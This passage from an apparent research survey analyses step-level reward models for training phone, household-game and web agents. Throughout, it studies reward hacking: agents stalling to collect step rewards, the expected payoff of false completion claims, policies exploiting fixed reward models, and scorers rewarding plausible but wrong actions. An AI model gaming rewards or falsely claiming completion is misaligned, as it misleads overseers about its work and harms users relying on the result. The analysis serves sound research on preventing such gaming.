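| Never finishes | 30 − 0.75 = 29.25 | 2.00 − 0.75 = 1.25 |
| Finishes at step 30 | 30 + 2 = 32 | 2.00 + 2 = 4.00 |

In this example, finishing at step 8 beats stalling almost entirely because of the discount, which would put finishing ahead by 3.99 to 2 even with no penalty for running out of steps. A penalty of 0.75 would hardly matter next to 30 undiscounted points.

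The last row points to a weakness: the terminal reward doesn't shrink with time, so an agent loses nothing by finishing late. Delaying gains the agent less than 0.01 at the first step, but more near the end. With one good step left, finishing immediately is worth 1 + 2 = 3 points. If the agent first takes a useless step that the judge approves, the return is 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5, and further delays can raise it to almost 4. The agent would risk running out of steps, and nobody has reported an agent doing this. Still, asymmetric discounting limits the gain from delaying without removing it. A reward for changes in progress, as in the loop theorem, would give no reward for the useless step as long as the estimate of progress was right.

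Under the penalty for acting after completion, an agent that completes the task at step 8 but keeps tapping loses 2 points for each further step, if the judge detects that the task is done. With no discount and a small reward for success, this penalty could encourage an agent to leave the last necessary step undone. The 2 points for a declared success need to be worth more than the step rewards the agent gives up by stopping, and the discount ensures that they are from the start of an attempt.

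The penalty for a false claim of completion is only slightly larger than the penalty for running out of steps. Consider an agent that is stuck and no longer earns anything for its steps. If the terminal judge accepts a false claim with probability p, making one is worth

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

on average. This is better than −0.75 once p exceeds 1/12, or about 8%. So whether the penalty deters false claims depends on how often the judge accepts failed runs, which a later section discusses.

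### Results on three benchmarks

Duan and colleagues used three sets of tasks to compare agents trained on both kinds of reward with a PPO agent trained only on terminal rewards. *UINavBench* (Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real iOS apps, so it is the closest to the training environment. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) has 133 tasks in 26 purpose-built apps that hold the data of one fictional user. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in Android apps, whereas the reinforcement learning used only iOS.

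These are the success rates after 336 updates, in percent:

| Agent | UINavBench | iOSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| PPO, terminal rewards only | 21.6 | 7.5 | 19.8 |
| PPO, step and terminal rewards | 32.4 | 2.3 | 32.8 |
| GiGPPO, step and terminal rewards | 28.4 | 9.8 | 31.9 |

Duan and colleagues developed GiGPPO, a variant of PPO. When its critic estimates the return from a screen, it also uses the return from the most similar screen in another attempt at the same task.

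Step rewards raised success by 10.8 points on UINavBench and 13.0 points on AndroidWorld over terminal rewards alone. The PPO agent also learned faster with step rewards, reaching success rates of 25.5% and 20.7% after 168 updates, more than the terminal-only agent achieved in twice as many.

The result on iOSWorld is reversed, but 2.3% and 7.5% are only 3 and 10 completed tasks, and a gap that small could be chance. GiGPPO used the same rewards as the weaker agent and completed 13 tasks, the most of any trained agent. Duan and colleagues attribute the generally low scores to unfamiliar apps and harder tasks. Sometimes the agent searched for one of the fictional apps, found a real app with the same name, and tried to install it from the App Store.

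The PPO agent with step rewards had scored 6.0% on iOSWorld after 168 updates, so its success rate fell as training continued. This is consistent with over-optimisation, but we can't tell without knowing whether the step judge's scores kept rising on these tasks, which the paper doesn't report.

None of these experiments separates the effect of the discount from that of the penalties. The terminal-only agent only shows what happens without any step rewards. After the run with stretched attempts, Duan and colleagues changed the training algorithm, the discount and the penalties, and cut the reward for success from 10 to 2. Running PPO with the new penalties but no discount would have helped to separate the effects of these changes. They also don't report how long attempts lasted after the redesign, so the success rates are only indirect evidence that the stalling stopped.

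In one published example, the task was to delete three recipes from a cooking app that contained many others. The agent trained with step rewards searched for each recipe by name, while the agent trained only with terminal rewards scrolled through the list until it ran out of steps. This suggests that step rewards needn't make an agent slow, but it is a single example, and the researchers selected it.

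### What strong discounting costs

Some steps are useful only because of what they make possible later. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web search that returns only a list of links, where the decisive evidence appears when the agent opens one of them. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward one step later counts for half, and a reward five steps later counts for about 3%.

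Suppose a phone agent has to book dinner for an evening when the user is free. It can check the calendar first, which takes three steps. The judge scores each of these 0 because they don't advance the booking, but they make possible three good steps worth 1 point each. Or the agent can go straight to the restaurant app, which earns 1 point immediately and then nothing, because the agent lacks the date. Without discounting, the calendar route earns 3 points in step rewards and the direct route earns 1. With the discount, the calendar route earns 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031, or about 0.22, and the direct route still earns 1.

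The terminal reward can correct this. Completing the task is worth 2.75 points more than running out of steps, so the calendar route has the higher return if it raises the chance of success by more than about 28 percentage points. But the terminal reward helps only if the agent sometimes completes the task during training. Until then, the agent depends on the judge to reward checking the calendar as a useful step immediately.

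Some researchers want agents to depend on a judge in this way. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent only on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent then has no reason to learn a multi-step plan that the overseer wouldn't approve of. It can still learn single steps that look better than they are, but *MONA* argues that this kind of reward hacking is easier to address. Apple's method only partly follows this approach, because the first step still gets credit for the terminal reward.

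Strong discounting can also work well when most of the benefit comes soon. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics chips and improve them over several rounds. Scoring each version only on its own failed to reward weak early versions that led to fast ones later, so they added the discounted scores of later versions. When they tested the models over eight rounds, a discount factor of 0.4 gave better results than 0.8. The final training run allowed only four rounds per attempt, so no reward was very far away.

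Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, provide a cleaner test of discounting. They trained agents on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps through tool calls and a program checks the result. The researchers ran these checks after every turn and rewarded the change in the share that passed. They then compared a discount factor of 1 with one of 0.95, applied to the final reward as well as the step rewards. These are the success rates on the standard test tasks, in percent:

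| Model size | No discount | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 71.5 | 68.5 |
| 9 billion | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| 35 billion | 78.7 | 65.1 |

The discounted agents took fewer turns and lost accuracy mainly on the harder tasks. For the 9-billion-parameter model, attempts at hard tasks shrank from 31.2 turns to 24.1, and success fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a "length tax." At a discount factor of 0.95, each extra turn cuts the credit that earlier turns get for later rewards by 5%, whether or not the turn was necessary. In more than nine out of ten groups where every attempt at the same task succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit, so the agents learned to skip turns, including ones that hard tasks require.

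The terminal reward for Apple's agent isn't discounted, so the agent may not suffer the same losses, even though its step rewards are discounted far more heavily. Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that a better step reward can make the discount unnecessary. Their agents gain nothing by stalling, because a turn that leaves the checks unchanged earns zero. This approach needs a program that can inspect the app's state, which designers working with live commercial apps usually don't have.

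A judge can penalize detours more directly. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent whose judge gives a step +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it led the task off course. The judge also counts the subgoals that the task requires, and the whole attempt earns

½ × (subgoals reached ÷ subgoals required) + ½ × (subgoals required ÷ steps taken)

An agent that reaches eight required subgoals in 8 steps earns 1 point, and one that takes 30 steps earns 0.63. The second term needs an upper limit, because otherwise an agent that gave up after one step would earn 4 points without reaching any subgoals.

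## Training too long against a fixed reward model: the household text game

In the mathematics and phone experiments, policies earned more reward by taking more steps, because training added up the step scores. Policies can also exploit a reward that isn't summed over steps. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained an agent to choose the action that a learned reward model rated highest at each step. Late in one run, the ratings kept rising while the agent completed fewer tasks. Choudhury calls the method AgentPRM, but it is different from the AgentPRM mentioned earlier, which scores promise and progress.

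The agent played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. It received a goal such as "heat mug and put it in cabinet", then typed commands such as "go to shelf 1" and read the game's replies, for up to 30 steps. The game tracks every object, so it can check success exactly. An apparent drop in success therefore can't be due to a faulty judge, as it might be on a live website.

### From recorded attempts to step scores

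The policy and the step reward model were both 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The policy first learned by imitation and then went through rounds of three stages each.

In the first stage, the current policy plays the training games several times each. These recorded attempts are called rollouts. Take a history s, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a next action a. The step's estimated value is

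Q̂(s, a) = average return of the rollouts that took action a after history s

The reward comes at the end of the game, so without discounting, this value is the share of those rollouts that succeeded, as with the booking page in the earlier example.

Many of these estimates are based on only a few rollouts. ALFWorld has 3,257 training games, so 10,000 rollouts spread evenly would give about three per game. If the true chance of success is one half, all three rollouts will succeed one time in eight, making the estimate 1. Fewer rollouts share the same history further into a game, and often there is only one, so the estimate is that rollout's result.

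The second stage fits the reward model, which reads a history and an action and outputs a number Q between 0 and 1. Training minimises

loss = −[Q̂ log Q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q)]

which is lowest when Q equals Q̂. For an estimate of 0.75, an output of 0.75 costs 0.56 and an output of 0.95 costs 0.79. One model has to fit all the estimates, so it averages out some of the luck across similar situations. It also has to guess about steps that no rollout contains.

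In the third stage, the policy writes two responses to a recorded history, each with reasoning and a command. The reward model ranks them, and training makes the higher-ranked one more likely. The policy can learn to write responses that the reward model overrates, but it can't accumulate points by prolonging the game, because the reward model scores each response on its own.

### Staying close to the previous policy

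The third stage doesn't simply maximise the score. It maximises

average Q(s, a) − β × KL(new policy ‖ previous policy)

The second term penalizes drift. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the previous policy's, and β weights the penalty. Choudhury measures the distance from the policy that produced the rollouts, not from the original one, because the reward model was trained on those rollouts.

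*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a standard result to show what happens to an overrated step under such a penalty. The best policy is the one in which

new probability ∝ previous probability × exp(Q / β)

Suppose the previous policy took a good step half the time and a bad one 1% of the time. The reward model scores the good step 0.8, mistakenly scores the bad one 0.9, and scores everything else far lower. If β is 0.1, the trained policy takes the bad step about 5% as often as the good one. If β is 0.02, it takes the bad step three times as often as the good one. A strong penalty therefore keeps rare mistakes rare, but it also holds back good steps that the previous policy seldom took.

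According to *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), Kwa and colleagues (2024) showed that even a well-chosen penalty of this kind fails when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few of them are enormous. AgentPRM avoids this problem because its scores stay between 0 and 1.

### Success falls while the step reward rises

To look for gaming, Choudhury trained a reward model on 10,000 rollouts, kept it fixed, and continued training the policy against it. This experiment measured over-optimisation directly in an agent. After 400 updates, success began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the step reward on validation data kept rising.

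Choudhury's explanation is that the policy moved beyond the behavior the reward model was trained on. The ranking may have made this worse because it ignores the size of the gap between scores, so 0.61 against 0.60 counts the same as 0.9 against 0.1. Early in training, many pairs contain one clearly worse response. Later, both are usually reasonable, so small scoring errors could decide more of the rankings, though nobody has tested this.

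The evidence is a single training curve, and it isn't clear which round it comes from. Its peak of 82% is well above the 73.9% that the agent reached in the first round of the main experiment. The round matters because the stricter definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* requires the policy to end up worse than it started. The final success rate of 70% is a decline if the run started from the policy produced by the first round (73.9%), but an improvement if it started from the original policy (64.9%).

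The study also doesn't show which actions the agent used to raise its score, and it gives no examples of failed games with high step rewards. The reward model reads the agent's reasoning as well as its commands, so one guess is that the agent learned to sound more convincing. Another guess is that it favored commands that usually come shortly before success, such as going to the microwave, when they were no use.

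The gap between score and success can be much wider than this. In the mathematics experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, scores passed 0.9 while accuracy was below 4%.

### More rollouts, and several reward models

Choudhury says gaming can occur when the policy drifts too far or when the reward model is trained on too few rollouts. To test the second cause, the paper compares 10,000 rollouts with 70,000 (about 21 per game). But for the larger number it reports only success rates, from a test in which reward models that predicted values and ones that ranked pairs of actions worked about equally well. It gives no matching curve for the step reward, so we can't tell whether the extra rollouts prevented over-optimisation, delayed it, or did neither.

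More rollouts should at least reduce the effect of luck on the estimates. For an opening move with a 50% chance of success, the typical error in the estimate falls from 0.29 with three attempts to 0.11 with 21. More rollouts help less with steps the old policy never takes, because those steps remain absent from the data however often it plays.

A second run with 10,000 rollouts went wrong in a different way. Success started at 64%, dropped to 32% and then recovered, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the reward model. To steady it, Choudhury brought in a reference policy with a success rate of 65%. Half of each step's training target still came from the agent's own rollouts. The other half was

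r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the reference policy's estimated chance of success before and after the step. Success then rose steadily for 700 updates and reached 82%. The improvement may owe a good deal to extra data, since V came from 70,000 rollouts of the reference policy. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but here it replaces part of a value estimate instead of being added to the reward, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover it.

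Choudhury also looked for a way to detect over-optimisation without measuring success, which is often expensive outside a game. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data. If the policy were exploiting one model's quirks, the other models' scores might stop rising, but all the scores rose.

An ensemble like this works best when its members make different mistakes. If each of five models had an independent 10% chance of overrating a bad step, all five would overrate it once in 100,000 cases. But these models learned from the same policy's games, so they probably lacked the same examples. *Multi-Reward Hacking* cites findings that ensembles of language models generally reduce hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors. Choudhury doesn't report whether the models disagreed more about individual steps as training went on. Such disagreement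 might have given a better warning than their average scores.

### Retraining on the new policy's behavior

In the main experiment, Choudhury replaced the reward model after each round. The new policy played the games, and Choudhury fit the next reward model to its rollouts.

This helps because a policy that exploits an error in the reward model also produces the data needed to correct it. Suppose the old reward model gives 0.9 to a step that the previous policy hardly ever took. The new policy takes the step often, and only two of ten rollouts that include it succeed, so the step's new target is 0.2.

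These results are from games that differed from the training games. "Best of 16" means the agent wrote 16 responses at every step and used the one with the highest score.

| Policy | Success | Average actions | Success with best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 14.9 | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 14.0 | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 12.6 | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 12.7 | 91.0% |

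The agent succeeded more often and took fewer actions, so there is no sign of the stretching seen in the phone agent. After round 1, best-of-16 selection added another 10.4 points using scores from the same reward model that the policy had just trained against, so higher scores still went with better steps at that stage.

Selection added only about 3 points in later rounds. Choudhury attributes this partly to limited room for improvement and partly to over-optimisation, because choosing the highest-scoring response also favors responses whose scores are too high. If 16 equally good responses have random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's score is too high by 0.18 on average. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, show that the deeper a search goes in mathematics, the more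 likely a hopeless partial solution is to receive a spuriously high score.

The rising success rates don't prove that gaming is gone. Choudhury describes rounds of 400 updates, and in the run with the fixed reward model, success began to fall only after 400. Stopping each round before success fell may explain part of the improvement. The algorithm also returns whichever policy does best on validation games, which would hide a decline. A fair test would give another agent the same total training without replacing its reward model, but the paper doesn't include one. It is also unclear how much data the reward models had, since the paper gives 10,000 rollouts per round in one place and 70,000 in another.

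The paper also has no step-reward curves for the later rounds. An agent could win more games overall while still collecting undeserved scores in the games it loses. The gain in the last round was only 2.3 points, or about three games. Choudhury suspects that the small model had reached its limit, but a new reward model with new errors could produce the same plateau. The drift penalty is measured from the latest policy each time, so it doesn't limit how far the agent moves over many rounds.

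Retraining also depends on ALFWorld's exact check. If a judge used in place of that check wrongly accepted failed attempts, the steps in those attempts would receive high targets, and retraining would teach the reward model to score those steps highly.

### Whether later studies measured over-optimisation

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, compared fixed and retrained step reward models on ALFWorld and on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. The policy's reward for a step is the outcome, +1 or −1, plus the average of three verdicts from the reward model, each also +1 or −1. These are the success rates, in percent:

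| Tasks | Before training | Fixed reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 39.0 | 51.1 | 55.6 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 44.9 | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| OSWorld, familiar | 40.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| OSWorld, unfamiliar | 16.1 | 19.8 | 20.0 |

Retraining the reward model helped on ALFWorld, adding about six wins in 140 games on the familiar tasks, but made little difference on OSWorld. The paper's main results don't compare the step reward with task success, so they can't show whether the policy over-optimised against the fixed model. The fixed model may just have been inaccurate. On ALFWorld it matched a stronger model's yes-or-no labels only 47.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from coin tosses, and retraining raised this to 52.4%. Much of the policy's improvement presumably came from the outcome reward.

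The retraining rule does not directly correct the reward model when all its verdicts wrongly approve a step. Each verdict's reward is the step's total multiplied by the verdict. If two verdicts approve a step in a failed attempt and one rejects it, the total is −1 + ⅓ = −0.67. The approvals receive −0.67 and the rejection receives +0.67, so the reward model learns to reject such steps. If all three approve, the total is −1 + 1 = 0, so every verdict receives zero reward. The algorithm also learns only from differences between verdicts on the same step, and here there are none. These unanimous errors are the ones a policy could exploit most reliably, although training on other steps might still fix them.

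A fixed model can also become less useful when the agent isn't gaming it. In Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *No More Stale Feedback*, a critic writes comments on an agent's attempt and the agent tries again. A 4-billion-parameter agent scored 91.25 on ALFWorld with a critic that trained alongside it. With a frozen critic it scored 85.75, slightly below the 87.50 it reached with no critic. The agent's typical mistakes had changed during training, so the frozen critic's comments no longer fitted them. The comments were not rewards, so the agent could not earn a higher reward just by pleasing the critic. Some of the benefit of retraining step reward models may likewise come from keeping up with the agent's new mistakes.

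Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, come closer to a test of over-optimisation. They retrain the reward model on better and worse attempts throughout training, and reward an action by how much more likely the reward model is to choose it than the latest policy was. On WebShop, a simulated online store, success reached 86.5%, compared with 77.4% for the same algorithm without step rewards. Step rewards and outcome rewards rose together, the opposite of Choudhury's curve, and the agent needed fewer steps. But both models used to calculate the step reward keep changing, which changes its scale and makes a rise hard to interpret. With a reward model that predicts success, as in AgentPRM, one could instead compare the predicted and actual success rates on the same attempts after every round.

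*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) changes the reward during training and does plot it against an independent measure, though its agent only holds conversations. A reward model scores each of the agent's replies to a simulated user, and the reward is the average score. The agent learned habits that the reward model overrated, such as asking several questions in one reply. The researchers added penalties for these habits as they appeared, and found that this helped in long conversations as well as single replies.

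Step labels can also come from replaying the game instead of from a model's predictions. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a successful attempt at an ALFWorld or WebShop task, removes one step and any later steps that depend on it, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, the step was redundant. The paper trains a model to recognise redundant steps and reduces the reward in proportion to the fraction of steps that are redundant. Replaying can't show whether a step that only gathers information was useful, so all such steps count as necessary. In principle, an agent with 2 redundant steps out of 10 could halve its penalty by examining things 10 more times.

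Live websites rarely allow such replays. In *PRO-CUA*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained web agents for ten rounds against a fixed judge, using the latest policy to collect new pages. In one comparison, a lenient judge approved more than 70% of proposed actions and a stricter one about half, yet the agents finished with nearly the same success rates, 36.6% and 36.8%, up from 27.5%. He, Yang and colleagues argue that training tolerates a noisy judge because errors average out over many steps. But errors wouldn't average out for a kind of action that the judge consistently overrates. They report step rewards during training but success rates only at the end, so readers can't tell whether success had peaked earlier.

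## Web actions that look right to a progress score

A web agent can fill in every field of a form, press the right buttons and still fail because one value is wrong. Live websites rarely offer the exact check that ALFWorld provides, so some developers train a model to score each step from the page and the agent's explanation. If the score depends on whether a field is filled but not on what it contains, the model rewards filling in the form even with wrong values. Of the three learned scorers discussed here, Web-Shepherd, WebArbiter and ProgRM, only ProgRM's developers used their scorer to train agents. After training, some agents made new mistakes of this kind, such as giving an article a thumbs-down when the task asked for a thumbs-up. The scorer sometimes rated these runs highly, but nobody counted how often.

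### How Web-Shepherd scores a step

In *WEB-SHEPHERD*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a step reward model for web navigation in two sizes, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The model first generates a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five, from the user's instruction and the address of the starting page. The items are deliberately broad. For example, one item may cover setting several filters, so the score doesn't depend on the order in which the agent sets them.

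Before the agent carries out an action, Web-Shepherd reads the checklist, the current page, the earlier steps, and the agent's reasoning and proposed action. It writes a paragraph of feedback, then marks each item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score is

score = average over the items of [P(Yes) + ½ × P(In Progress)]

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. An item with a 0.7 probability of "Yes" and 0.2 of "In Progress" contributes 0.8. Web-Shepherd does this five times and averages the results. The averaging makes a large difference. In tests on recorded tasks, the larger model ranked the right action first at every step in 63.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% when the researchers took a single set of written answers at face value.

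Items that the agent completed earlier still count as "Yes", so the score measures total progress so far. Using it as the reward at every step would again reward an agent for waiting.

### A booking form with one wrong date

Take the user who wants a table for four on Friday at 7 pm. Suppose the restaurant's form asks for a name, a phone number, the party size, the date and the time. The agent fills in all five fields but selects Saturday. It then proposes to press "Reserve", explaining that it has entered all the details. Here is how two imaginary scorers might mark that step:

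| Checklist item | Scorer that reads the values | Scorer that only sees full fields |
|---|---|---|
| Open the booking page | Yes (1) | Yes (1) |
| Fill in the form for four people on Friday at 7 pm | In Progress (0.5) | Yes (1) |
| Submit the reservation | No (0) | Yes (1) |
| Tell the user the booking number | No (0) | No (0) |
| Score | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The inattentive scorer would also give 0.75 to a form with the right date, so its scores give the agent no reason to check the calendar.

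Averaging also shrinks the penalty when the scorer detects the error. Suppose it marks the form as "In Progress" but gives full credit for submitting it and reporting a booking number. The finished run then scores (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.875, although the user has no table on Friday. A separate item for each field would make the scorer check each value, but a single wrong value would then lower the score even less.

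Kim and colleagues report that Web-Shepherd's most common errors include misreading the page, misjudging what an action will lead to, and inventing checklist items, such as one to apply a filter that the website doesn't have. They don't test it on forms like this.

### The 40,000 training examples

To build the training set, human annotators wrote tasks for 50 websites and recorded themselves completing them. Reviewers discarded 15% of the data, leaving 851 tasks. GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each task from the instruction and the recorded actions, and another model added a reason for each action after the fact. The researchers then generated more instructions and checklists, bringing the total to about 3,600 checklists.

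The training set also needed wrong actions, so the researchers had several language models propose alternatives at each recorded step. They used rules to remove alternatives that might also have worked, such as clicking a search box before typing in it, and kept up to five per step. This left 9,473 chosen actions and 30,960 rejected ones, which together make up the advertised 40,000 and form about 31,000 comparisons between a right and a wrong action.

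The rejected actions are ordinary mistakes by models that were not trained to get high scores from Web-Shepherd. The rules reject clicks on the wrong element and "unrelated inputs", but it is unclear whether they would reject "Saturday" in a field that should contain "Friday". Web-Shepherd's training data may therefore include few forms with a plausible but wrong value.

Kim and colleagues tested it on 776 recorded steps, each with one right action and four wrong ones. The larger model ranked the right action first at every step in 85% of tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, but the test included only 20 WebArena tasks. On three groups of tasks from real websites, it did so in 51.3% to 61.2% of tasks.

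The researchers also used the scores to guide an agent. At each step, GPT-4o-mini generated 20 responses, and the agent carried out whichever of the five most frequent actions scored highest. The success rate on 165 WebArena tasks rose from 23.64% to 34.55%, and from 31.52% to 39.39% when GPT-4o proposed the actions.

### WebArbiter's case against checklists

In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that checklist scorers fail when page layouts vary and often give credit to superficially correct actions. In one of their examples, an agent on the code-hosting site GitLab had to find the merge request (a proposed code change) behind a broken link and see whether its author had replied. The two proposed actions were clicking the search box and opening an arbitrary merge request from a list. Web-Shepherd marked "Review Merge Request Content" as done for the second action because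 it would open a merge request. Going by Web-Shepherd's written answers, opening the arbitrary request scored 0.4 and clicking the search box scored 0.

This is much like accepting Saturday for Friday, because the page was the right type but had the wrong content. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their criticism, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

Their alternative, WebArbiter, takes two proposed actions and the agent's reasons for them. It summarises the page, writes weighted criteria for the current step, compares the actions against them and names the better one. With five candidates, it runs a knockout tournament. The researchers trained it on the same data as Web-Shepherd. They first trained it to imitate comparisons by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 10,000 pairs. They then used GRPO on the rest, with a reward of +1 for choosing the right action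 and −1 for the wrong one.

To test it, they collected 1,150 steps from four sources, again with one right action and four wrong ones per step. These are the percentages of steps where the right action beat all four alternatives:

| Source of tasks | Web-Shepherd (8 billion parameters) | WebArbiter (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (many real websites) | 73.69 | 89.53 |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | 43.88 | 68.66 |
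| AssistantBench (open-ended tasks on real websites) | 30.00 | 70.00 |
| WorkArena (workplace software) | 25.53 | 70.19 |
| Average | 43.28 | 74.60 |

GPT-5, prompted as a judge, averaged 65.50%. Random scoring would rank the right action first 20% of the time, so Web-Shepherd did little better than chance on WorkArena, which includes many forms. Both scorers did best on Mind2Web, which covers the same kinds of website as the training data.

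Even this benchmark provides little evidence about wrong values. Most of the wrong actions are clicks. Typing into a field accounts for 20.3% of the right actions but only 8.3% of the wrong ones, and some of those wrong actions presumably use the wrong field.

WebArbiter also guided agents better on WebArena tasks. With GPT-4o-mini proposing the actions, the average success rate across five websites was 40.52% with WebArbiter and 34.34% with Web-Shepherd. With GPT-4o, the averages were 47.01% and 40.65%. But Zhang and colleagues copied Web-Shepherd's results from the earlier paper, and the percentages imply that the two papers used different numbers of tasks. On the site for managing an online store, where most tasks follow a standard pattern, Web-Shepherd was slightly ahead with GPT-4o-mini and level with GPT-4o.

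WebArbiter writes out its reasoning, but an agent's description of an action can still mislead it. In one test, where the task was to set a GitLab status, an agent's action was described as clicking "Set status" but gave the wrong element number. WebArbiter listed "correct element reference" among its criteria and still preferred this action because the description fitted the task. In another test, it preferred hovering over a link to clicking it, on the grounds that hovering was safer, although hovering did nothing. An agent trained against WebArbiter might learn to give convincing reasons for wrong clicks, or to choose actions that are safe but useless.

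### How ProgRM treats detours

*PROGRM* (2025) trains a scorer to estimate what share of the task is complete and uses the change in that estimate as the agent's reward. It gets the training labels by comparing successful runs.

For each task, an algorithm groups similar successful runs. Within each group, it finds the longest sequence of actions that the runs share in the same order, even if other actions come in between. The paper calls this sequence a recipe. To label a run, the algorithm picks the recipe that the run completes most fully. Steps that match the recipe are key steps. For instance, the third key step in a four-step recipe gets a progress label of ¾. Every other step keeps the label of the key step before it.

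Suppose the recipe for rating an article is to open the search page, type the title, open the article and tap the thumbs-up. An agent that scrolls twice along the way gets these labels:

| Action | Progress label | Reward if the scorer has learned the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Open the search page | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Type the title | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Scroll through the results | 0.50 | 0 |
| Open the article | 0.75 | 0.25 |
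| Scroll down the article | 0.75 | 0 |
| Tap the thumbs-up | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The scorer gives no credit for the detours. To enlarge and balance the training data, the researchers also made new successful runs from existing ones by adding or removing useless actions, such as scrolling down and back up. These extra runs may have helped the scorer learn to ignore detours, though the paper reports no test of this.

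The matching could be too generous on forms. When the algorithm compares runs, clicks have to match exactly, but typed text gets partial credit for similar meaning. If the algorithm finds key steps the same way, typing "Saturday" could get much of the credit for typing "Friday".

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter agents on an Android version of the how-to site WikiHow and tested them on 150 tasks. They compared the recipe labels with labels from milestones built into the test environment and with an outcome reward model that predicts only whether a run succeeded. The "in-page" tasks involve actions such as rating or bookmarking an article.

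| Reward during training | Success, all tasks | Success, in-page tasks | Failed runs that the scorer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 56.00% | 84.31% | – |
| Outcome reward model | 58.67% | 78.43% | 33 of 62 |
| ProgRM, recipe labels | 59.33% | 82.35% | 11 of 61 |
| ProgRM, milestone labels | 62.00% | 88.24% | 2 of 57 |

With recipe labels, the agent completed only one more task than with the outcome reward model. The counts in the last column, calculated from the paper's percentages, appear to come from the trained agents' own runs, since the number of successes matches in each case. That makes them more informative about training than tests on other models' actions, but without counts from before training, we can't tell whether the agents had learned to produce runs that the scorers wrongly accept.

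Agents made the thumbs-down mistakes when trained with the outcome reward model or the recipe labels, the two rewards under which in-page success fell. *PROGRM* attributes the mistakes partly to the scorers, which gave some of these runs high scores. The recipe wouldn't give credit for a thumbs-down, so the scorer trained on its labels must have learned them imperfectly. Chance could also explain the drops in in-page success, which were only three tasks under one reward and one task under the other. Agents trained with ProgRM got stuck repeating useless actions less often than the others, which is expected if detours earn nothing.

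Two ablations used the milestone labels. In the first, the researchers rewarded each step with the progress made over the last three steps instead of one, and success fell from 62.00% to 54.00%. A longer window can reward detours, which may explain part of the drop. If a key step raises progress from 0.25 to 0.50 and the agent then scrolls twice, each scroll also earns 0.25, because progress is still higher than it was three steps before. In the second, they trained for about 30,000 steps instead of 20,000, and success rose to 67.33%. So the agent hadn't started to decline by then, although the paper has no curve comparing its reward with its success.

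### Ranking recorded actions and surviving training

Kim et al. and Zhang et al. measured how well their scorers rank actions that other models proposed, and left training an agent against those scorers to future work. Training is a harder test because the agent shifts its behavior toward whatever scores higher.

Suppose a scorer chooses correctly in every comparison except those involving a form with a wrong date, which make up 1% of a benchmark. Its accuracy is 99%. But if wrong dates are easier to enter than right ones, an agent trained against it could learn to enter a wrong date every time.

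Kim and colleagues present the search with five candidate actions as a way to assess over-optimisation without reinforcement learning. The search applies some optimisation pressure, since success would have fallen if bad actions had mostly received the highest scores. But it can only choose among actions that an untrained model already proposes often, whereas training can make a rare action common. In Choudhury's household game, choosing the best of 16 responses also raised success, yet success still declined by the end of a long training run against a fixed reward model.

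Kim and colleagues also compared Web-Shepherd's score for the final step of each run with its average score for the earlier steps. Runs with a larger rise at the end succeeded more often, while GPT-4o-mini's scores showed no clear pattern. They conclude that Web-Shepherd is less susceptible to over-optimisation. That is plausible, but these runs came from the same search, so the correlation might not hold for an agent that had learned what raises the score.

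In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues trained a scorer with reinforcement learning alone, without first having it imitate o3. Its ranking accuracy rose from 39.18% to 86.00% on Mind2Web, but fell from 42.79% to 35.80% on WebArena and from 53.33% to 33.60% on AssistantBench. A developer who tested only on Mind2Web would have thought the scorer much improved. On new websites, the scorer has to score actions unlike those it learned from. This also happens when an agent searches for the scorer's errors, though the two situations aren't the same.

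Some evidence from training suggests that written reasoning helps. In *SWE-World* (2026), software agents trained against a model that judged their finished work. When the model gave verdicts without reasoning, after about 20 training steps the agents began submitting short, invalid solutions that it accepted. When it included reasoning, training remained stable. This comparison concerns final verdicts on code, so it only suggests that WebArbiter might hold up better in training than a scorer without reasoning.

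### Web agents in training

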